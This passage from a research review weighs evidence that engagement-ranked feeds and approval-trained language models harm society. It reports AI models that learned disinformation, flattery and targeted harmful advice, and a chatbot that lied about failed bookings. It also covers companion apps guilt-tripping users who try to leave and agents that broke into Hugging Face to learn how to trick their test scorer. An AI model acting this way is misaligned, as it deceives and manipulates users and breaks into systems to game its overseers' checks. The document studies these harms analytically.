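cost to the creator = q + γg

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The 1 is what a user gets from a post that took no effort. Users ignore any post whose value to them is below zero. The platform shows the most engaging of the remaining posts, and its creator earns 1.

Because users walk away from worthless posts, a creator who wants to add more tricks must eventually add quality as well. Posts with more clickbait therefore tend to be better in other respects. If tricks are free (γ = 0), every creator adds as many as users will put up with, and can then beat the others only on quality. With two creators, the model gives these averages:

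| Ranking rule | Quality of the post shown | Tricks in it | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this case, users see posts under engagement ranking that are as well made as they would be if the platform ranked by quality, but the tricks cancel out the whole benefit. Users would be better off if the platform chose posts at random, in which case creators would make no effort and use no tricks.

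Quality stays at its full level only if tricks take no effort and users are alike. If tricks take half as much effort as quality (γ = 0.5), creators put much of their effort into tricks and average quality falls to about 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort figuring out how to game them. When users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, the audience splits and each creator has less to gain from quality. With ten sufficiently different groups of users, average quality can be 0.1 or lower even when tricks take no effort. Ranking by engagement can then also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

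The researchers looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, measuring tricks by the tweeter's anger and quality by the number of likes. Anger and likes were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor support for the model because likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

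The model shows that a supply-side effect, meaning a change in what people post because of what ranking rewards, can be an ordinary case of objective misspecification. In the model, no idea spreads by being copied, and ranking by quality removes the tricks. In practice, a platform can't observe quality directly, although it could ask users about it. Testing a flawed target on existing posts may also understate its harm, because creators will make new posts to suit it.

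### Simulated users without engagement ranking

A better target would help less if people's own habits of sharing and following caused the problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) studied this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by building a small platform whose 500 users were all run by a language model. Each had a profile drawn from a survey of American voters, including age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

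The users soon sorted themselves by party. The E–I index, the share of links that cross party lines minus the share that don't, averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means only about 8% of links crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of the posts getting 90% of the reposts. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

On Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, half of each feed consisted of popular posts by people the user didn't follow. Their claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation is therefore not quite true of that platform. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. The most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56, so ranking explained much of the inequality. But the network stayed just as divided, and the link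 between partisan views and influence grew stronger.

Five other changes didn't solve the problem either. The most successful one favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning. It raised the share of links across party lines to about 13%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing users more from the other party did little, because they still engaged mainly with their own side.

Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is a feedback loop that works without ranking. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts and follow some of them, and those accounts then supply more of what the followers see. If real people behave this way, the selection argument is correct that removing the optimiser wouldn't remove the selection pressure. Companies would still be responsible for the repost button and for the inequality that ranking adds. The simulation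 also provides little evidence about hostility, because its main results concern who follows and reposts whom, not whether users learned to write differently. Among real Facebook users, a large cut in posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes, so a divided network may be less harmful than it appears.

Simulated users could easily be more partisan than real ones. A language model given a profile marked "Republican" may produce a stereotype. It has also learned from text from real platforms, so it may reproduce habits that ranking helped to create. Two other language models produced the same general pattern, but they could share these faults. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models are biased and hard to check against human behaviour, and they call their findings a starting point.

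*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a researcher at Meta, reports a more encouraging comparison with people. In its simulation, 13,835 users saw real posts from X over 20 steps. Adding verified news to their feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a similar study of people, and the effect was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. This supports using simulations to predict the direction of a short-term response. It doesn't validate a whole social network that simulated users built over thousands of steps, where small errors in how they choose whom to follow could accumulate. The experiment on X is another reason for caution, because people who switched to the ranked feed changed whom they followed.

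## Natural experiments and documented cases of harm to whole populations

The claim that feeds are a catastrophic risk requires evidence of much larger harm than the trials on individual users found. Those trials could have missed effects that appear only when a whole community uses a platform. Researchers can rarely assign whole towns or colleges to a platform, but natural experiments sometimes approximate this.

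A natural experiment is an event that exposes some people to something and spares others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. If a technical fault cuts off one town's internet but not its neighbour's, researchers can compare the two towns almost as if a lottery had decided which one lost access. But they can study only what happened to vary. With social media this has usually been access, because a platform reaches one place before another or stops working for a day. Companies tend to change their ranking for everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. A natural experiment can therefore measure harm from social media without determining whether ranking caused it.

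### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it spread from college to college, and people needed a verified college email address to join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes rather than levels.

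| Students reporting depression | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that got Facebook | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| College still without it | 18% | 21% | +3 points |

Depression rose by 3 points even without Facebook, so the method attributes only the other 3 points to Facebook. This assumes that depression would have risen equally at both colleges without Facebook. The assumption needs checking because Facebook started with selective colleges, whose students already reported worse mental health. That gap would bias the estimate only if it was widening for other reasons. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access for different lengths of time, and found more harm among those who had had it longer.

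Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Under assumptions the researchers call "relatively strong", Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

Engagement ranking can't explain this result. Most American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so few were left without it for comparison when the company introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves with others. The harm was greatest among students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Facebook's arrival also changed how much students thought their peers drank.

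The survey didn't record which students used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college. It includes any harm to students who stayed off the site and any effect students had on one another. The study can't show what happened after 2008, when users may have learned to cope better or new features may have made things worse.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, including property damage, assault and arson, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They measured online hostility each week by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a right-wing party opposed to immigration. They measured each municipality's exposure by the share of its residents active on that page.

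Attacks were more common in weeks with more of these posts, and the increase was larger in places where more people used the page. Müller and Schwarz give the example of Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in their use of the page. Between a quiet week and a heated one, attacks would rise more in the city with greater exposure, and the extra rise would equal about 35% of the average attack rate. The AfD's local vote share didn't explain the difference.

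People in these places might still have reacted more strongly to the news for some other reason, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when Facebook was unavailable. They found eight major nationwide Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. During the local internet outages, attacks were about 70% lower than average, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared. During the Facebook outages, which left the rest of the internet working, heavy Facebook use also stopped predicting a larger rise in attacks.

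The 70% figure probably rests on very few attacks. The average municipality had one incident about every 150 weeks, so 313 typical weeks would contain about two. When Müller and Schwarz assigned the internet outages to random places and weeks, 97% of 500 attempts gave a weaker result for the link between Facebook use, posts and attacks. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the estimate of the effect's size is still imprecise. The figures come from a 2019 draft of the paper, which a journal published in 2021.

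An outage removes all of Facebook, so this study also measures the effect of access. Facebook was ranking its feed by then and may have promoted hostile posts, but an outage would have blocked a chronological feed too. Some of the results fit the argument from selection, in which ideas compete for attention. Posts about refugees had a weaker link to attacks in weeks when the Brexit vote, the European football championship or Donald Trump's election drew attention away from them. The link was stronger where AfD users liked and commented more, although likes and comments could also have raised the posts' ranking. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook helped turn existing hatred into violence, not that it created the hatred.

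### The first users of a Russian network

The German results may partly reflect timing. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) note in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that people who would have attacked refugees anyway might have done so in weeks when hostile posts were common. Their own study covers nine years of hate crime in Russia, so short-term shifts in timing affect its results less.

Pavel Durov launched VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook, in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. Most of the first users were his fellow students, and their friends and relatives at home became more likely to join. VK therefore spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. Bursztyn and colleagues compared 625 cities, adjusting for how many students each had sent some years earlier and later to account for the possibility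 that cities that always sent more students were also quicker to take up social media.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that VK had no consistent average effect on hate crime from 2007 to 2015, though they couldn't rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city already was, measured by votes for the nationalist party Rodina in 2003, before VK existed. Where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more victims of hate crime, while the effect was close to zero where it had done worst. The results were stronger for attacks by groups, which suggests that VK helped xenophobic people find one another and organise. But ethnic attacks by individuals increased too, so they think VK also persuaded people.

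To look for persuasion, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018, using a method that lets people hide their answers. One group counted how many of four harmless statements they agreed with. The other group did the same with those four statements plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agreed with the extra statement, without revealing any individual's opinion. That share was about 38%, compared with 33% when the researchers asked directly.

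In cities with 10% more VK users, the share of people with xenophobic views was 9.5 percentage points higher. This estimate is hard to take literally, because at that rate doubling the number of VK users would push the average share above 100%. The median city had only 39 respondents, and the number of Durov's classmates was a fairly weak predictor of VK use, so the true effect could be much smaller.

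VK use did not significantly change the hostility people admitted to when asked directly. If this finding is right, experiments that rely on direct questions could miss a rise in prejudice. The problem is probably smaller in American studies of affective polarisation, because people have less reason to hide their dislike of the other party.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured how many people used VK, not how it ranked posts. They were testing the theory that extreme views spread because people with similar views can find each other more easily. Their results therefore support the claim that hostile ideas can spread even if no algorithm promotes them, but the violence increased only where such ideas were already popular.

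### Myanmar in 2017

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that the country's top generals should be investigated for genocide. It also found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. Schulman (2019), writing for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, called this the only case so far in which the UN had accused a social media company of playing a part in genocide.

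Facebook conceded in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By the following year it had banned senior members of the military and several armed groups, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The 2018 concession was mainly about moderation, but Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that its parent company, Meta, had contributed substantially to the abuses.

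The state also promoted hatred of the Rohingya. State media were using slurs against them in 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online. Coda Story describes how the Ministry of Information and the army's psychological warfare directorate later filled social media with pictures of dead Hindus, whom they said Rohingya insurgents had massacred. They wanted to deflect criticism of atrocities against the Rohingya. A government chooses what this kind of propaganda promotes and pays to distribute it, so the propaganda doesn't depend on ideas competing freely.

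Weak moderation would have done damage under any ranking, because Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese and calls for violence could stay up even in a chronological feed. Ranking may have added to the damage by showing such posts to more people when they drew angry comments. Evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets makes this plausible, but it comes from American users in 2023. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which rewarded comments and reshares, came too late to contribute to the violence of 2017. To separate the effect of ranking from other causes, researchers would need Facebook's records of why particular posts reached so many people, or a comparison with users in Myanmar whose feeds were unranked.

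Research on access hasn't settled the matter either. Most people in Myanmar went online by phone, largely through the Facebook app, so Tähtinen (2021) used mobile coverage in *When Facebook Is the Internet* to estimate where Facebook was available. On average, conflict was less common in those places, though access may have escalated conflict where ethnic tension was high. The findings changed in the paper's 2024 revision, which is a reason to treat them with caution. The revision reports no link between access and more conflict in general, but suggestive evidence of a slightly higher probability of conflict in the Rohingya crisis.

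Even a firm finding of no local effect wouldn't rule out a role for Facebook. Soldiers acting on orders could attack a village whether or not it had a phone signal, and posts read elsewhere in the country could have made the campaign more popular. By 2018 a little over 30% of the population had internet access, and 40% of those people named Facebook as their main source of news. They made up only about 12% of the population, but they could pass on what they read.

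Despite the German results, cutting off access isn't always safer, because an outage that interrupts hate speech can also help the better-armed side in a conflict. When the government shut down the internet during fighting in Rakhine in 2019, the political scientist Bridget Welsh told the Los Angeles Times that the shutdown gave the military an advantage over the Arakan Army, a Buddhist militant group.

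### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Hate media contributed to mass killing long before anyone ranked posts by engagement. In 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse reception, which depended partly on the hills between them and the transmitters. He concluded in 2014 that the broadcasts had increased participation in the killing.

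The people running RTLM wanted to promote violence, and a radio transmitter let them reach thousands of people at once, so their message did not have to spread by being copied. Everyone within range heard the same programme, with no recommender system adjusting it for each listener to raise a measured score. Media can therefore contribute to mass killing without a misspecified objective or competition among memes.

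Critics question how much radio contributed to the killing. People within range of a signal didn't necessarily listen to it, and other researchers give more weight to face-to-face recruitment by local leaders and armed groups. Bursztyn and colleagues note that speeches by senior officials, including Prime Minister Jean Kambanda, were integral to RTLM's propaganda. Some listeners may have been obeying their government rather than changing their opinions.

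The comparison limits what we can conclude about ranking from Myanmar. In both countries, people with power and weapons organised the violence and used the most effective medium available. Ranking could still have added to the harm in Myanmar, but the fact that hatred appeared on Facebook before the mass killing doesn't show that it did.

### Legal cases over addictive design

Lawsuits and regulators have concentrated on a different harm, addictive design, which means features that keep people on a platform longer than they want to stay, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. Meta and YouTube faced trials over it in the United States in 2026, and the European Commission has also brought proceedings.

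Features such as endless scrolling can do harm under any ranking rule, because a chronological feed can be endless too. Like other self-control problems, the ones they cause fit the misspecification argument well. But a court decides whether a company's conduct harmed particular people or broke a particular law, so its verdict isn't an estimate of the design's harm to a population. Proof that an app is hard to put down also isn't evidence that it has changed what a society believes.

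### The scale of the harm

Myanmar and Rwanda suffered mass death, which is one part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so some of the harm in these cases was more than societal. But media was only one contributor. Governments and armed groups organised the killing for their own ends, and no AI system or self-spreading idea had taken power from them.

People also kept some ability to respond. In 2017, Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete clearly illegal content. Research by Jiménez Durán and others, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that the law made posts less toxic and reduced hate crimes. Such measures can't undo deaths, but they are hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of control.

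None of these cases involves a permanent or global loss of human control. People who predict such a loss have to argue that future systems will be fundamentally different from these, or that small harms will accumulate until people can no longer reverse them. Natural experiments would do little to detect a global loss, because they rely on comparing affected people with unaffected people.

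## Experiments on language models rewarded for approval or attention

In Germany, Russia and Myanmar, people wrote the hostile posts and software could only help spread them. A language model can also write the messages, and its developers can train it on how audiences respond. Researchers can study the effects in a laboratory by comparing the same model before and after training.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

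In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model further on the message that most of the 20 preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before that message. In another version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

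Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. A model that had not improved would win 50% of these contests. GPT-4o also checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback, with arrows showing the share of harmful messages before and after training.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
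| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

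Nine of the ten harm rates rose, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 even though it won more readers, so gaining an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

The training method that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The paper's abstract instead pairs the 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from a different training method.

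El and Zou also count fairly minor errors as harm. One news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. A pitch for a watch case mentioned silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Such errors matter, but they are much less serious than an organised campaign of lies.

The results also depend on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

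In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. El and Zou didn't repeat this check for votes or engagement. They note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm.

This training fits both explanations of the harm from feeds. The target is misspecified because it rewards approval and leaves out truth, and the audience's choices act as a selection pressure on the messages. Here selection is just the means by which the flawed target shapes the messages. El and Zou claim more broadly that competition will push companies into a "race to the bottom", in which honest sellers lose to deceptive ones. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each model faced only its own untrained version and no company had to choose between honesty and sales.

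A better training objective or an outside rule might prevent some of the harm. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour that nobody asked for, and that safeguards can reduce it. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no similar barrier for sales or social media, and anyone can train an open model such as Llama without asking its developer.

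### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

El and Zou's models had to please a majority, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and can give each a different answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

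One experiment trained Llama-3-8B with simulated users in four settings. In one, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that encouraged it. In the other three, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip without knowing that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming to have made bookings that hadn't gone through.

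Williams and colleagues then changed the drug-use setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that sensible users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of good advice 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

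| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

Encouraging every user would drastically lower the score, but encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 1.4 points. A company that tracked average approval would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests also often missed the problem. The trained models frequently scored no worse than before on tests for toxic language or sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice, even though it improved the test scores. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the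 chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling instead.

These results come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. They argue that the danger is realistic if even a few real people reward bad advice. The model must also be able to identify those people, which is easy when the person rating the answer is also the person in the conversation, but much harder when a developer pays strangers to rate answers.

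The behaviour differs from the user tampering in earlier simulations, in which a recommender first spent time changing people's opinions. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two exchanges. The model mostly exploited weaknesses users already had, so it didn't need to plan far ahead. When the researchers tried longer conversations, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much.

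### The GPT-4o update

Within six months, OpenAI released a model trained partly on real ratings of this kind. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025 as an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

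OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked helpful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

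OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The new model's results on general tests of behaviour looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the training. User approval was therefore part of both the training and the case for release. Christiano had predicted that developers would start to train on whatever they used to check their models.

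By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could affect a great many conversations. But the company could still correct its mistake, as Facebook and X could with their ranking weights. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the same statement in which OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

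### Are users' preferences to blame?

OpenAI's account suggests that ratings make models sycophantic. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models designed around people's well-being, says this is predictable. If the people who compare answers prefer those that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will agree too much.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that sycophancy comes mainly from training on people's preferences. Developers usually train a model in at least three stages: first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good example answers, and then to produce answers that people prefer. The paper concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in the first two stages. It also argues that blaming users' preferences shifts attention from developers, who choose how to train the model and benefit when flattery keeps people engaged.

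The GPT-4o episode doesn't settle which explanation is right, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Both could be partly right, since a model could learn to flatter early on and later ratings could make it worse. But they suggest different remedies, because if sycophancy comes mainly from the first two stages, ignoring users' ratings would leave most of it in place. Even then, the fault would be a kind of misspecification, because a target that rewards imitating people also rewards imitating their flattery.

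### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers have tested whether sycophancy does harm by randomly assigning people to agreeable or less agreeable chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

For a 2025 draft, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

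In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right afterwards, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by about half a point. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

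The experiment compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable chatbot making people doubt themselves. It also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised. Still, it is good evidence that approval can be a bad guide to the quality of advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models become more sycophantic when a message contains emotional context, so people may get the most flattering advice when they are upset.

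Part of this harm falls on people who aren't using the chatbot. If a user doesn't apologise to a friend, the friend is harmed too, but only the user rates the answer. A chatbot that served the user's considered wishes might still take her side too often, because some people would rather feel right than reconcile. Similarly, the simulated Twitter feed gave users the posts they wanted but didn't show them fewer attacks on their opponents.

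### Companions that don't want users to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app.

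Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to an average of 37.4% of the goodbyes, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, and others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. A single app is weak evidence that business models cause the behaviour, but it shows that a companion app can respond to goodbyes without manipulation.

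De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly varied the companion's reply to the goodbye, and people could leave at any time.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
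| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement fits the number of messages better than the time spent, which rose about sixfold at most. People stayed because they were curious or, in some cases, because they were annoyed and wanted to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

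This is one of the clearest cases of proxy failure, because engagement rose while people were trying to stop. The tactics may not help the companies for long, since in a further experiment they made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others. However, the study doesn't establish how the replies arose. Developers may have trained for engagement, or the models may have picked up clingy behaviour from fiction and from characters that users designed.

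### Persuasion against human experts

Flattery and clinging work on people who have chosen to talk to a chatbot about themselves, but a political campaign or charity could use a model to change people's minds on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading models and several groups of people persuaded participants in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral subject.

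| Human persuaders | Change they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and did hours of paid research. AI beat them mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

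In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. A developer who rewarded a model only for changing minds would therefore give it a stronger incentive to make many claims than to check them.

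Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People also trusted AI more after talking to a model that promoted the theories. But large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

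The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision to donate. A lasting change of 2 points from one conversation could still matter in a close election, but a campaign would first have to persuade people to chat for 14 minutes without being paid.

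In these trials the researchers told the models what to argue for, and the models complied. Any harm from such persuasion would come from the aims of whoever runs the model. It wouldn't require a misspecified objective or the spread of ideas from person to person.

### Agents that tried to game their scores

Developers also score AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

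The two sets of findings plausibly share a cause, because both scores were flawed proxies. The chatbot that lied about failed bookings is an intermediate case, since it exploited its user's inability to see the error. But the comparison is limited because the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user. El and Zou's models may have had no plan, since training could simply have made popular phrases more likely.

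The agents' behaviour is closer to the paperclip story, because they broke into another company's computers as a step towards a score. The models that wrote sales pitches and flattered users gained no such access, and the companies running them could retrain or replace them. A capable agent that resisted correction would therefore lead more directly to permanent loss of control than a flattering chatbot would.

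Flattery is harder to notice than a break-in. Hugging Face had good reason to investigate and object to its break-in, whereas a flattered user may be pleased with the result. Companies can protect a software scorer by isolating it from the agents, but they can't isolate users from a chatbot that exists to talk to them. To discourage flattery, they would have to judge the chatbot's answers by something other than immediate approval, such as accuracy or the user's opinion months later, and accept that some users might prefer a more flattering competitor.

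## Evidence that AI changes culture and spreads ideas of its own

A chatbot might change a culture without flattering or persuading anyone, if its users pick up its words and ideas and pass them on. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed a framework for studying this in "Machine culture" (2023). As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it, machines can generate new cultural variants, transmit them and select among them, and so take part in every step that evolution requires. Han, Leibo and colleagues give examples in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). An image generator can produce hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds, chatbots pass on knowledge to huge numbers of people, and recommender systems affect which work finds an audience.

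People often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AI is changing culture, that it is making culture more uniform, and that it is making culture worse.

### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and for "usefulness", meaning how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book.

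| Compared with people writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b:

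similarity = 100 × (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

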